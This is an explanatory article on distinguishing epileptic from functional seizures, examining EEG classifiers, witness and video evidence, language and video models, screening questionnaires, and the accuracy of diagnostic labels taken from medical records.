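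The same software reached an AUC of 0.978 on a public collection of EEGs from Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, again using only recordings without discharges, but that test included only about 30 people. Zanardini and colleagues had tried 120 combinations of settings for each of ten types of measurement and kept the best combination for each type in the final model. They chose these settings using the same patients they then tested the model on. With 1,200 attempts and so few patients, some combinations will do well by luck. The selection may have raised the Rotterdam result too, but luck has less influence on a group of 141.

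### How a classifier can recognise the patient instead of the disease

Choosing settings on the test patients is a mild form of leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. Leakage is more serious when researchers cut each recording into short segments and split them at random between training and testing, because segments from one patient can then end up in both sets.

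*EEG Complexity Analysis of Psychogenic Non-Epileptic and Epileptic Seizures* (Shokouh Alaei, Kouchaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Hinchliffe and colleagues reported about 95% accuracy in distinguishing functional from epileptic seizures on EEGs recorded before or between episodes. Their classifier gave each new EEG segment the diagnosis of the most similar segments in its training data. But the study split its data into training and test sets by segment, so the training data usually included other segments from the same person.

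Suppose 74 patients each contribute 12 EEG segments, and researchers randomly divide the 888 segments into ten parts, train a classifier on nine and test it on the tenth. For each test segment, about ten of that patient's other 11 segments will be in the training data. A patient's segments resemble each other because the skull, electrode positions, medication and resting rhythm are the same in all of them. The classifier could therefore match each test segment to the right patient and copy that patient's diagnosis. It would score close to 100% without learning anything about epilepsy, and it would do no better than guessing on a new patient.

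The remedy is to put all of a patient's segments in either the training set or the test set. Shokouh Alaei and colleagues did this with 74 patients in London, 46 with functional seizures and 28 with epileptic ones. They trained on 73 patients, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each patient. They measured entropy, which is low when a signal is regular and high when it is unpredictable. They tested 216 combinations of nine kinds of entropy, eight types of classifier and three ways of using the recordings. The best combination had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 72.4%.

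Even this result may be partly luck, since it is the best of 216. It also depends on comparing a minute of EEG from just before a seizure with a minute from between seizures. A hospital that has the minute from just before a seizure has also recorded the seizure, which is usually much better evidence. With only the EEG from between seizures, the best balanced accuracy was 61.5%.

The groups also differed in sex. Women made up 32 of the 46 patients with functional seizures but only 10 of the 28 with epileptic ones. Classing every woman as having functional seizures and every man as having epilepsy, without using the EEG, would have given a balanced accuracy of 67%. That is higher than the software's accuracy on EEGs recorded between seizures and not far below its best result. Shokouh Alaei and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance may have biased their findings.

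*From Annotation to Prediction* cites a review of EEG software that lists leakage as a persistent limitation, along with small data sets and a lack of testing on patients from elsewhere.

### What happens with the patients doctors actually have to diagnose

Faiman and colleagues avoided most of these problems in their study of 148 unmedicated adults, but their software could not reliably tell the groups apart. They matched the groups for age and sex, divided the data by patient, and analysed 20 seconds of normal-looking EEG from each person. They first tested two measures that earlier research had linked to epilepsy: the strength of theta waves, which are slower than the resting alpha rhythm, and the frequency at which the alpha rhythm peaks. A classifier using these measures was right 48% of the time, no better than chance. They then computed 6,425 measures for each of 21 electrodes and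 used software to select the most informative. Accuracy ranged from 45% to 60%, depending on the electrode.

The first classifier seemed to do better, at 70%, on the 30 people who had discharges elsewhere in the same recording. But 28 of those 30 had epilepsy, so a doctor who saw the discharges and diagnosed epilepsy in all 30 would have been right 93% of the time. Faiman and colleagues suspect the classifier was detecting traces of nearby discharges. At most, staff might treat such a result as a reason to keep recording longer.

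Faiman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies were more encouraging partly because many of them compared people with established epilepsy to healthy volunteers. When Faiman and colleagues compared only their own clearest cases, people with epilepsy who had discharges and people with functional seizures whose EEGs were entirely normal, the expected difference in theta waves began to appear. It was too weak to help once they included everyone else. Varone, Boulila and colleagues made a similar comparison in *A machine learning approach involving functional connectivity features*, distinguishing people with functional seizures from healthy volunteers with 91% accuracy. Doctors rarely have to make that distinction, because the patients they assess have already had seizures.

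The other reason is medication. Some anti-seizure drugs strengthen slow waves or slow the alpha rhythm, and almost all the earlier studies that found differences included patients with epilepsy who were taking such drugs. A classifier trained on these patients' EEGs might learn to detect the effects of the drugs. It would then tend to confirm a mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy in people already taking them.

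The study does not rule out EpiScalp, which measures how the electrodes influence one another. Faiman and colleagues examined each electrode separately, and 20 seconds of EEG may be too short to reveal a difference. They also left out 29 people whose diagnosis remained uncertain, which probably made the task easier. Their anonymised data are available to collaborators, so EpiScalp's developers could test the tool on unmedicated patients they did not select.

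## Seizure descriptions and videos as evidence

When a routine EEG is inconclusive, the doctor has to rely on descriptions of the episode and, increasingly, on videos of it. Software can now analyze both. But Wunsch and Hier (2026) point out in *Large language models for neurology* that language models can reason only about what someone has recorded. If nobody noticed whether the patient's eyes were open, neither a neurologist nor a program can work it out from the account.

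### What a witness remembers

Noble, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?*, showed 300 adults in the UK a home video, nearly seven minutes long, of a 50-year-old woman having a functional seizure. After nine minutes of unrelated tasks, roughly the time an ambulance takes to arrive, half answered 15 questions about the seizure and the other half described it in their own words. Either two or seven weeks later, about as long as patients wait to see a specialist, 269 of the 300 answered the 15 questions. Five neurologists who had watched the video supplied the correct answers.

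| Correct answers | Soon after the video | After 2 weeks | After 7 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 questions | 67% | 59% | 53% |
| Whether her eyes were closed | 85% | 58% | 41% |
| Whether her head moved from side to side | 59% | 35% | 31% |
| Whether her limbs moved out of step | 45% | 39% | 36% |

Participants were most accurate about large movements, the length of the seizure and whether the woman was conscious. They were less accurate about several signs that help doctors recognise a functional seizure, and their memory of her closed eyes faded especially fast. A doctor could not have identified the reliable witnesses by how confident they were, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.16 at two weeks and 0.33 at seven (1 would be a perfect correlation).

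To see how this forgetting affects a diagnosis, suppose that patients close their eyes in 80% of functional seizures and 5% of epileptic ones, and that when the eyes were open, witnesses wrongly report them closed 10% of the time. These figures are invented, but the chance that a witness correctly reports closed eyes comes from the experiment. If a patient has a 50% chance of functional seizures before the doctor asks about the eyes, the witness's answer changes that chance as follows.

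| Source of information | Chance of functional seizures if the eyes were reportedly closed | Chance if not |
|---|---|---|
| A clear video | 94% | 17% |
| A witness, soon afterwards | 84% | 26% |
| A witness, seven weeks later | 75% | 42% |

After seven weeks, a witness who doesn't report closed eyes has told the doctor very little.

In an earlier experiment with a video of an epileptic convulsion, Noble and colleagues found similar recall (62%, 54% and 50%). Answering detailed questions straight away seemed to help those participants remember more later. It did not help with the functional seizure, where participants who answered the questions early scored 55% at follow-up, compared with 58% for those who wrote a free description. Early questions can still be useful if a paramedic writes down the answers, because the neurologist can then read an account from the day of the seizure.

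Real witnesses may do worse than these participants, who knew they were about to watch a seizure and saw all of it, whereas a frightened relative may arrive halfway through. But relatives often see several episodes, and the experiment used only one video. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been matters of judgement, since only 80% of the neurologists gave the same answer to a typical question about the video.

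### What patients notice about their own seizures

Patients can miss their own seizures. Hannon, Fernandes and colleagues, in *Over- and underreporting of seizures*, analysed video-EEG recordings of 3,407 people who had worn the equipment away from hospital between 2020 and 2022. Patients had not reported 64% of the epileptic seizures that staff found on the recordings. In 58% of the events that patients did report, staff saw no change in either the patient's behaviour or the EEG.

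The 64% is a share of seizures, not of patients, so a few people with many brief seizures could account for much of it. False reports can be just as concentrated. In *High precision in epileptic seizure self-reporting with an app diary*, six patients made 76% of the false reports in the group that used paper diaries. Some of the unconfirmed events in the home recordings may also have been small focal seizures that scalp electrodes missed. That would fit with the proportion of unconfirmed events being higher in people with focal epilepsy (23%) than in those with generalized epilepsy (10%).

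Both kinds of error will affect any software that asks patients how often they have seizures. They matter less for someone with one dramatic type of collapse, because the patient or a bystander will usually notice it. Someone whose only seizures are brief lapses of awareness may have nothing to describe.

### What doctors can tell from a video

With a video, doctors don't have to rely on a witness's memory of whatever the camera captured. In *Home Videos as a Cost-Effective Tool for the Diagnosis of Paroxysmal Events*, 301 paediatricians and paediatric neurologists judged 12 episodes in infants. On average, they identified 7.5 correctly from a written description and 8.4 when they also had a home video. The video raised the share of doctors who were right by about ten percentage points for three of the six epileptic seizures and made little difference for the other three. It helped much more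 with one infant's non-epileptic involuntary movements, which 32% of the doctors identified from the description alone and 59% with the video.

Epilepsy specialists can diagnose adults' seizures very well from videos. In a study by Tatum and colleagues, experts who watched smartphone videos correctly predicted a video-EEG diagnosis of epileptic seizures 89.1% of the time, and did better still with the patient's history. About 71% of the videos were of adequate quality, according to *Global Dynamic Impression for Differentiating Between Epileptic and Psychogenic Nonepileptic Seizures* (Avraham, Spierer and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the study.

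General neurologists are less accurate. For *How Neurologists Combine Clinical Signs and Subjective Factors*, Muthusamy and colleagues asked 22 neurologists in Melbourne, none of them epilepsy specialists, to judge 22 clips without any history. The clips lasted 30 to 45 seconds, and half showed epileptic seizures and half functional ones. Grouped by years of experience, the neurologists were right in 75% to 83% of cases, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be chance.

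The study also tested what predicted whether a neurologist's answer was correct. Noticing closed eyes barely predicted it (AUC 0.53), and no other single sign did better than 0.56. Combinations of signs that included eye closure raised the AUC to 0.69. Adding the number of colleagues who had seen the same combination raised it to 0.72, and adding the neurologist's own certainty raised it to 0.88. These AUCs measure how well each factor predicted a correct answer, not how well eye closure distinguishes the two kinds of seizure, so they do not contradict the results from Mostar, where resisted eye opening separated the two groups well.

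The neurologists' certainty was therefore much more informative than that of the witnesses in the British experiment. As one would expect, it was lowest for focal seizures with automatisms (repetitive, purposeless movements such as lip-smacking), where it averaged 68%.

Doctors and nurses without this training do little better than chance. Avraham and colleagues showed ten videos to 108 doctors, nurses and medical students in Haifa, Israel. Viewers who had not yet been trained classified 53% to 55% correctly. After a lesson of about five minutes, the averages were 76% and 78%. The lesson taught them to look at how the movements change. In a functional seizure, a movement tends to start suddenly, stop and start again in much the same form. In an epileptic seizure, the movements build up, change in speed and direction, and fade.

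An improvement of more than 20 percentage points in five minutes is impressive, but the test was narrow. All ten seizures involved movement, and the team that taught the rule had also invented it. The videos showed the epileptic seizures in full but only part of the longer functional ones, which may have given viewers an extra clue. The benefit may also fade. Avraham and colleagues cite a study in which medical students improved after an hour's lecture but later forgot some of what they had learned.

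Home videos often miss what the doctor needs to see. Dissouky, Kochs and colleagues (2026), in *Functionality of symptoms and interpersonal communication in home video recordings*, had 598 home videos from patients in Bonn, but only 310 (52%) were suitable for their analysis. A clear video can also mislead if it starts too late. *Pitfalls using smartphones videos in diagnosing functional seizures* describes a patient whose doctors had correctly diagnosed epilepsy from the history. A phone video then suggested a functional seizure, but it showed the period after an epileptic seizure. The patient needed long-term video-EEG monitoring to resolve the contradiction.

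### How patients talk about their seizures

Researchers at the University of Sheffield have studied both what patients report about their seizures and how they describe them. People with epilepsy tend to volunteer details of how a seizure feels and work hard to find the right words. People with functional seizures more often talk about where the seizures happened or their consequences, and say less about the experience itself. Ford, Pevy and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?*, cite studies in several languages in which linguists told the two groups apart with high accuracy using only features of the conversation.

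The Sheffield group then tried to automate the method. Pevy and colleagues wrote a program that measured language features in transcripts of patients describing their seizures. Its best result was 81% accuracy in distinguishing epilepsy from functional seizures, so it would probably be less accurate for new patients. In a separate study, the group collected descriptions with a "digital doctor", a talking head on a screen that asks patients eight recorded questions, which they answer aloud.

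The best system in that study used answers to a symptom questionnaire to separate fainting from seizures, then used the patient's language to separate epilepsy from functional seizures. Scoring a questionnaire by computer makes sense because no single symptom is enough for a diagnosis. *Validation of a Machine-Learning Clinical Decision Aid for the Differential Diagnosis* cites earlier research in which clusters of features distinguished the causes of blackouts better than individual features did.

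### GPT-4 and the cases neurologists found easy

Ford and colleagues gave 41 of the digital doctor's transcripts to GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Sixteen came from people with epilepsy and 25 from people with functional seizures, and the median length was 399 words. Without any examples, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 57%. It recognised 75% of the functional cases but only 40% of the epileptic ones. One example of each condition raised its balanced accuracy to 64%, but two or three examples did not improve it further. Three neurologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, averaged 71% on the same transcripts.

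GPT-4 did much better, at 81%, on the 18 cases that all three neurologists had diagnosed correctly. The neurologists were right about all 18 by definition, so this result doesn't mean the model outperformed them. The published figures also let us work out how everyone did on the other 23 cases. The table uses plain accuracy, the share of all answers that were right.

| | All 41 cases | The 18 that all three neurologists got right | The other 23 |
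|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 61% | 85% | About 42% |
| Average of the three neurologists | 72% | 100% | About 49% |

Neither GPT-4 nor the neurologists did better than chance on the 23 harder cases. The neurologists' accuracy is low partly because these are the cases that at least one of them got wrong. Some of the recorded diagnoses may also have been wrong, since participants who joined through charities reported their own.

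The transcripts of the 18 easy cases had a median of 684 words, compared with 304 for the rest. Ford and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 would do better with more detailed descriptions. That is likely, but patients with clearer symptoms may also have had more to say. To separate the two explanations, researchers could interview the same patients twice, once briefly and once at length.

GPT-4's score is weak evidence about today's models, because Ford and colleagues tested a version from April 2024 that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Ge, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care*, searched for studies up to May 2026 and found only two that tested whether language models can use text to distinguish epileptic from functional seizures. Both used GPT-4 or older models, and the second used summaries of medical records instead of patients' own words.

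A current model would probably make better use of the same 41 transcripts. It could exceed the neurologists' 71% by picking up on features of language that usually only linguists notice. But the neurologists were much less accurate than such specialists normally are in a clinic, which suggests that the transcripts lacked important information. The digital doctor asked every patient the same questions and could not follow up on vague answers. Asking for more detail might improve a model's accuracy more than interpreting short answers better would.

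### What software can see in a video

Most software that analyses seizure videos is designed to detect seizures, often in people already known to have epilepsy. *Automated Video-EEG Analysis in Epilepsy Studies* (Zuev, Salmagambetova and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detected tonic–clonic seizures with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 92%. It also cites reviews which found that no current model reliably detects every type of seizure. A seizure detector can alert a carer at night without having to distinguish an epileptic convulsion from a functional one.

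Two recent studies tested general models on that harder task. In the first, which Ge and colleagues summarise, Patel and colleagues gave versions of Google's Gemini 24 smartphone videos from 15 patients, without any clinical history. The models classified 6 to 13 of the videos correctly (25% to 54%), but their self-reported confidence was high. They did somewhat better when the camera focused on the face or upper body. With so few videos, the results are too imprecise to rank the models, but none came close to the experts in Tatum and colleagues' study.

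*Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)* (Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues, 2026), the second study, is much larger and uses 438 videos of 116 adults in a monitoring unit, chosen by reviewers at UCLA. Epilepsy specialists and trained annotators marked which of 20 signs each video showed and when. The benchmark has seven tasks, including recognising signs, timing them, putting them in order, writing a report and making a diagnosis. The researchers tested 11 models whose weights are public, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial models.

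When the models diagnosed seizures directly from the 82 test videos, their average F1 score was 0.70. F1 combines the positive predictive value (PPV) with sensitivity, here for epileptic seizures:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The published results imply that about 68% of the test videos showed epileptic seizures. A program that answered "epileptic" every time would therefore have a PPV of 0.68, a sensitivity of 1 and an F1 of 0.81. Only Lingshu-32B, a medical model, had a higher F1, at 0.84. It found all the epileptic seizures but appears to have recognised only about 5 of the 26 non-epileptic ones.

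A two-stage method raised the average F1 to 0.86. The model answered yes or no to each of the 20 signs, and a conventional statistical classifier used those answers to make the diagnosis. The best version, which used a model with extra training on seizure videos, reached an F1 of 0.96.

That F1 of 0.96 is hard to interpret. The published PPV (0.93), sensitivity (0.99) and accuracy (91%) can all be right only if about nine in ten of the videos showed epileptic seizures. In such a set, answering "epileptic" every time would give an F1 of about 0.95. If only 68% of the videos showed epileptic seizures, as seems to have been the case for most of the other models, at least one of the three figures must be wrong. The test videos also came from only 24 patients, so a few people with distinctive seizures could strongly affect the result.

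The models had difficulty partly because they received very little of each video. For the diagnosis, most of them received 60 still frames spread across the recording, or one every two seconds for a two-minute seizure. With so few frames, they could hardly apply the rule from Haifa, which depends on changes in the rhythm of the movements. For recognising signs, the models received two frames a second, and raising this to ten improved the average F1 by 0.08. But clinicians who saw the same frames still did better than the best models, so missing frames explain only part of the gap.

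The models also recognised some signs much better than others. The F1 score was 0.6 to 0.8 for sustained stiffening but below 0.4 for subtle mouth movements such as lip-smacking. They were poor at telling the patient's left from right. After extra training on a small number of examples, the specialised models output "left" every time.

The text and video models both did best on the easier cases. GPT-4 did best on the transcripts that all three neurologists had read correctly. The video models did best on obvious movements and did poorly on the automatisms that the Melbourne neurologists were least certain about. Even the UCLA test was easier than ordinary practice, because the reviewers had chosen videos with clear movement and a full view of the body. These tools have not yet been shown to help experts with the cases they find hard.

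### Tools for health workers without a neurologist

A tool that gets only the easier cases right could still help people who find those cases difficult. The untrained staff in Haifa were barely better than chance, and in many poorer countries a patient may never see a neurologist. Several groups have built structured questionnaires for health workers in these countries, mostly using much simpler methods than a language model.

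One of them, Epilepsy Diagnosis Aid, began with a study of 67 patients at a clinic in Nepal. According to *Managing Epilepsy by Telemedicine in Resource-Poor Settings*, the researchers calculated a likelihood ratio for each of 50 routine questions. This is how much more often people with epilepsy answer yes than people without it. *Telemedicine for Epilepsy Support in Resource-Poor Settings* explains that the tool uses the 11 most informative questions. It starts with the odds of epilepsy before any questions and multiplies them by the ratio for each answer:

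odds after the questions = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₁

If the odds are even and two answers have ratios of 3 and 2, the odds become 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. This method assumes that each answer adds independent information. If the second answer repeats what the first implied, the odds should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. Signs of a convulsion often occur together, so the tool could give probabilities that are too extreme. The ratios are also uncertain because they come from only 67 people.

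A later app kept a neurologist involved. In *Validation of an epilepsy management smartphone application in Pakistan* (Patterson, Larik and colleagues, 2022), a health worker who was not a doctor entered patients' answers and emailed the app's summary to a neurologist in the UK, who suggested how to manage each case. Of the 59 patients, 33 later saw the neurologists in person, and two of them (6%) had been misdiagnosed. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, and nobody rechecked the other 26 in person. The result is encouraging. It shows that a specialist can diagnose from a well-organised account, but it doesn't show that the app can replace the specialist.

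Ryvlin and colleagues describe a newer tool developed from far more data, the records of 4,097 people in Kenya, Ghana, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. Of these, 1,985 had convulsive epilepsy and 2,112 were matched controls. The developers started with about 170 possible questions and looked for those that community health workers could answer reliably. The tool covers only convulsive epilepsy, so it is not designed for people whose seizures involve only staring or strange sensations. It was also developed by comparing people with epilepsy to controls, which is a different task from distinguishing epileptic convulsions from functional ones.

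Questionnaires may also need checking in each new place. *Epilepsy in low- to middle-income countries* reports on the Epilepsy Diagnostic Companion, an app for recognising convulsive seizures. When researchers retested it at sites that had supplied some of the original data, its sensitivity and specificity varied substantially, even within one region. Translation may change how people understand a question about "losing awareness", and the conditions that resemble epilepsy may differ from place to place.

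A simple questionnaire can help decide who needs a proper assessment, even if most of the people it picks out do not have epilepsy. In *Low prevalence of epilepsy and onchocerciasis after more than 20 years*, a survey in Nigeria's Imo River Basin, 43 people answered yes to at least one of five questions, and only four of them had epilepsy. The reported specificity of 56.7% is misleadingly low because it counts all 39 false positives but only the 51 people with negative answers whom a doctor examined, out of roughly 800. If hardly any of the others had epilepsy, the true specificity was about 95%. The questions let the doctors concentrate on 43 people instead of about 850, but a health worker who treated all 43 for epilepsy would have treated 39 people who did not have it.

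Health workers may not always need software to improve. In Haifa, five minutes of teaching raised accuracy on ten videos, at least for a short time. A fair trial of a diagnostic app would compare workers who use it with similar workers who have had a short lesson, and would include patients with fainting and functional seizures as well as epilepsy.

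## Diagnostic labels taken from medical records

UCLA's set of seizure videos covered only 116 patients, because each had to stay in a monitoring unit. Hospital records hold notes on many thousands of people with seizures, along with the diagnoses their doctors gave them. Developers can use those diagnoses as labels for the cases that train or test a tool. These labels are easy to obtain, but usually nobody has checked them against a recorded episode.

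### Three ways a label can be wrong

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which American hospitals also use for billing. In the tenth edition (ICD-10), codes beginning with G40 mean epilepsy, F44.5 means functional seizures, and R56.9 means "unspecified convulsions".

Suppose the woman who collapsed in the supermarket has functional seizures, but her record carries an epilepsy code. Her neurologist may have diagnosed functional seizures and a clerk may have picked the wrong code, which anyone who reads the neurologist's letter can correct. Or the neurologist may have mistakenly diagnosed epilepsy, in which case the letter, the prescriptions and the code all match the wrong diagnosis. Or the neurologist may never have decided. If the letter mentions a possible seizure and a possible functional episode, and she never comes back, the code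 records an unsettled diagnosis as a definite one.

Some doctors deliberately write ambiguously about functional seizures because they fear lawsuits or think insurers pay less for psychiatric codes, according to research on "diagnostic hedging" cited by Jonah Fox and colleagues in *Validation of ICD codes for the identification of patients with functional seizures*. Fox and colleagues say these doctors are wrong about insurers, since most American insurers pay the same for EEGs and clinical care whether the patient has functional seizures or epilepsy.

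### How often the codes are right

Fox and colleagues reviewed 800 charts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They chose 400 at random from the monitoring unit's patients. The other 400 came from patients anywhere in the hospital system who had one of four codes. Half of each group came from 2012–2013, when the hospital used the older ICD-9, and half from 2022–2023. The reviewers graded each diagnosis of functional seizures by the 2013 levels of certainty, without seeing the codes. The table gives the share of patients with each code who had functional seizures at any level.

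| Code | Meaning | Monitoring unit | Whole hospital system |
|---|---|---|---|
| F44.5 (ICD-10) | Functional seizures | 58 of 60 (97%) | 80 of 100 |
| 300.11 (ICD-9) | Conversion disorder of any kind | 25 of 28 (89%) | 59 of 100 |
| R56.9 (ICD-10) | Unspecified convulsions | 87 of 193 (45%) | 16 of 100 |
| 780.39 (ICD-9) | Other convulsions | 78 of 185 (42%) | 20 of 100 |

The specific codes were usually right when doctors used them, but doctors often left them out. In the monitoring unit, 58 of the 87 patients with functional seizures (67%) had the code F44.5, and only 25 of 81 (31%) had the older code 300.11. The code for unspecified convulsions was nearly useless for telling patients apart, because 193 of the 200 had it.

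F44.5 looks less accurate outside the monitoring unit mainly because many of the diagnoses outside it were unsettled. Only 2 of the 100 patients with the code had definite epilepsy and no functional seizures. Most of the others whose functional seizures the reviewers could not confirm had no EEG or too little information in their records. The same was true of 300.11. Of the 41 patients with that code whose functional seizures were unconfirmed, two had epilepsy, two had other non-epileptic events, and 37 had no EEG or too little information. The code is right for 59 of 63 patients (94%) if those 37 are left out, and for the 59% shown in the table if they are all counted as errors.

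Across the hospital system, 166 of the 400 patients (42%) had no clear diagnosis, compared with 70 of 400 (18%) in the monitoring unit. Some of the 166 probably had epilepsy with a normal EEG, because the reviewers accepted epilepsy only if the EEG was abnormal. The reviewers also had only the record, so if a doctor had misread a patient's recording years earlier, the reviewers would probably have repeated the mistake and counted the code as correct.

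Codes can be much less reliable elsewhere. Fox and colleagues cite a study of veterans' hospitals in Connecticut in which F44.5 was right for 44% of patients on average, and for between 14% and 65% at individual centres. According to that study, the record system's diagnosis search may have led doctors to the wrong code. In the Norwegian count of functional seizures, only 24% of the confirmed patients had F44.5 and the rest had a general code for convulsions, so a developer who collected cases by F44.5 would have missed about three quarters of them.

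### What EpiScreen learned from

EpiScreen, a tool from the University of Minnesota, was trained on diagnostic labels taken from medical records. It uses clinical notes to classify patients as having epilepsy or functional seizures, ideally before video-EEG monitoring. Its developers used 13,633 records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (2008 to 2019) and the University of Minnesota's own medical centre (2011 to 2024). The Beth Israel records are available to researchers in a database called MIMIC-IV.

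The developers selected patients by diagnosis code. They then read the discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, and kept only patients whose main diagnosis in the summary matched the code. They excluded anyone with codes for both conditions and edited the notes to reflect what was known before the diagnosis.

Checking the summaries should catch most coding errors, but it can't catch a wrong diagnosis, because the same mistake appears in both the summary and the code. Excluding mixed diagnoses probably also missed many patients who had both epilepsy and functional seizures. In the 2022–2023 monitoring group at Vanderbilt, eight people had definite epilepsy and documented or clinically established functional seizures, but only three had codes for both. Two had only the functional seizure code, and three had only an epilepsy code. If the Boston and Minnesota records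 were similar, most patients with both conditions stayed in EpiScreen's data labeled with only one of them.

EpiScreen is built on existing language models. The developers tried four, with 32 billion or 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and fine-tuned them, which means they continued the models' training on notes paired with labels. To save computing power, they froze the original parameters and trained only small additions to them. For a table of parameters **W**, the adjusted table is

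**W** + 2**BA**

where **B** has 16 columns and **A** has 16 rows. If **W** has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, but **B** and **A** together contain only 256,000, or 0.4% as many.

To classify a note, the model gives a score to each of two possible answers, *s*ₑ for epilepsy and *s*ᶠ for functional seizures, and the software converts the scores into a probability:

P(epilepsy) = exp(*s*ₑ) / (exp(*s*ₑ) + exp(*s*ᶠ))

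The probabilities of the two answers always add up to 100%, so a patient who only faints would still be classified as having one condition or the other.

The best versions of EpiScreen reached an AUC of 0.875 on the Boston records and 0.980 on the Minnesota records. EpiScreen also worked on records from a hospital outside its training data. A version trained on only a twentieth of the Boston training data reached an AUC of 0.924 in Minnesota and 0.806 in Boston. Its results improved with more training data and then levelled off.

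Oddly, the model was trained in Boston but did better in Minnesota, so something about the Minnesota records must have made them easier to classify. A different proportion of epilepsy patients cannot fully explain this, because the AUC does not depend on how common a condition is. The Minnesota notes may have been more detailed, the patients' conditions easier to tell apart, or the labels more accurate. The notes may also have revealed more of what the doctors already believed.

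### An older score with better labels

The developers compared EpiScreen with the Functional/Dissociative Seizures Likelihood Score (FSLS), the history-based score that clinicians tested on written cases. Two versions of EpiScreen wrongly classified 145 and 206 of the Minnesota records as epilepsy, while FSLS wrongly classified 360. When the developers trained FSLS at one hospital and tested it at the other, it did no better than chance.

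FSLS did much better when its own developers tested it. *Quantifying the impact of a computer-aided diagnostic score on the clinical diagnosis* reports an accuracy of 77% in new patients and 81% at an outside centre. The developers trained the score on 1,126 patients with video-EEG diagnoses, using logistic regression to weight items from the history, then tested it on 490 patients whom staff had asked a standard set of questions. EpiScreen's developers rebuilt the score using hospital notes and labels based on codes. A doctor's note may leave out much of what an interviewer would ask, so the poor result across hospitals may be due more to missing answers than to the score itself.

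Because the labels came from video-EEG, FSLS could be right where neurologists were wrong. UCLA Health's *Getting help for non-epileptic seizures* describes an earlier form of the score, tested on 1,616 patients, of whom 361 had functional seizures. The score identified 84% of those with functional seizures, about the same share as neurologists, but it made different mistakes. Only 3% of patients were missed by both. If each missed 16% and their mistakes were unrelated, about 2.6% would be missed by both.

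A score is useful as a second opinion when it makes different mistakes from the reader. The score raised accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points in two groups that made up 66% of the 163 readers of the 117 written cases. The other groups had no net change. The cases were hard even for epilepsy specialists, who were right about 67% of the time before they saw the score. Because 85 of the 117 patients (73%) had only epileptic seizures, someone who answered "epileptic" every time would have been right more often than the specialists, but would have missed every functional seizure.

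### What wrong labels do to a test result

Wrong labels distort a test in the same way as mistakes in a reference standard. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records labelled either "epilepsy" or "functional seizures", and 100 of the labels are wrong. Three tools classify all 1,000 patients. The first is right about every patient. The second repeats every label, including the wrong ones. The third is right about 95% of patients, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels.

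| Tool | Patients it classifies correctly | Accuracy measured against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right about every patient | 100% | 90% |
| Repeats every label | 90% | 100% |
| Right about 95% of patients | 95% | 86% |

The third tool matches the label for 855 of the 900 patients with correct labels. It also matches 5 of the 100 wrong labels, because it is wrong about those patients too. A developer who relied on measured accuracy would choose the tool that repeats the labels, which is the worst of the three. That tool would never identify a misdiagnosed patient, because it always agrees with the record.

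Wrong labels limit the AUC as well. Let *a* be the share of patients labelled "epilepsy" who really have functional seizures, and *b* the share labelled "functional" who really have epilepsy. If a tool's scores reflect only what the patients have, and not the mistakes in the labels, its highest possible AUC is

1 − (*a* + *b*) / 2

If both shares are 10%, even a perfect tool can reach only 0.90. EpiScreen's 0.980 in Minnesota therefore means that *a* and *b* add up to about 4% or less, or that the tool reproduces some of the wrong labels. The labels may be that accurate, because the developers had removed patients whose codes and summaries disagreed. But most published misdiagnosis rates for epilepsy are well above 4%, although they include some people who had fainted rather than had functional seizures. Researchers should check a sample of the Minnesota labels against video-EEG before taking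 0.980 as a measure of diagnostic skill.

Wrong labels cannot explain every poor result. Ge and colleagues summarise a study in which ChatGPT-4 assessed 597 emergency patients and the researchers treated the neurologists' diagnoses as correct. The model's sensitivity was 17.6% and its specificity was 81.4%, so it diagnosed epilepsy in 17.6% of the patients whom neurologists thought had it and in 18.6% of the others. Some of the neurologists' diagnoses may have been wrong, but if they were better than chance overall, the model did no better than chance.

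### Neurologists with and without EpiScreen

EpiScreen's developers also tested whether it could help doctors. They gave 300 cases from the Boston test records to a pair of neurology residents and a pair of senior neurologists with more than ten years' experience. Each pair agreed on a diagnosis for each case. When the pairs had EpiScreen's help, they also saw its answer and the sentences that had influenced it most.

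| | Without EpiScreen | With EpiScreen | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | 238 of 300 (79.3%) | 264 of 300 (88.0%) | 8.7 percentage points |
| Two senior neurologists | 245 of 300 (81.7%) | 268 of 300 (89.3%) | 7.6 percentage points |

The developers report an improvement of "up to 10.9%". This is a relative gain, the two residents' 26 extra correct answers divided by their original 238. If both readings covered the same 300 notes, the gains by the residents and the two senior neurologists are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.02 for each pair). However, four doctors are too few to show how much others would gain. If each pair reread the notes with EpiScreen's help, they may also have done better because they had seen them before.

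Without EpiScreen, the residents did little better than if they had called every patient epileptic. About 77% of the cases had an epilepsy label, so that approach would have been right in about 231 of 300 cases, and the residents were right in 238. They could have been right about 183 of the 231 epilepsy cases and 55 of the 69 functional ones, which is about 79% of each. They could also have been right about 220 of the epilepsy cases (95%) but only 18 of the functional ones (26%), in which case they would have missed most of the patients EpiScreen is meant to find.

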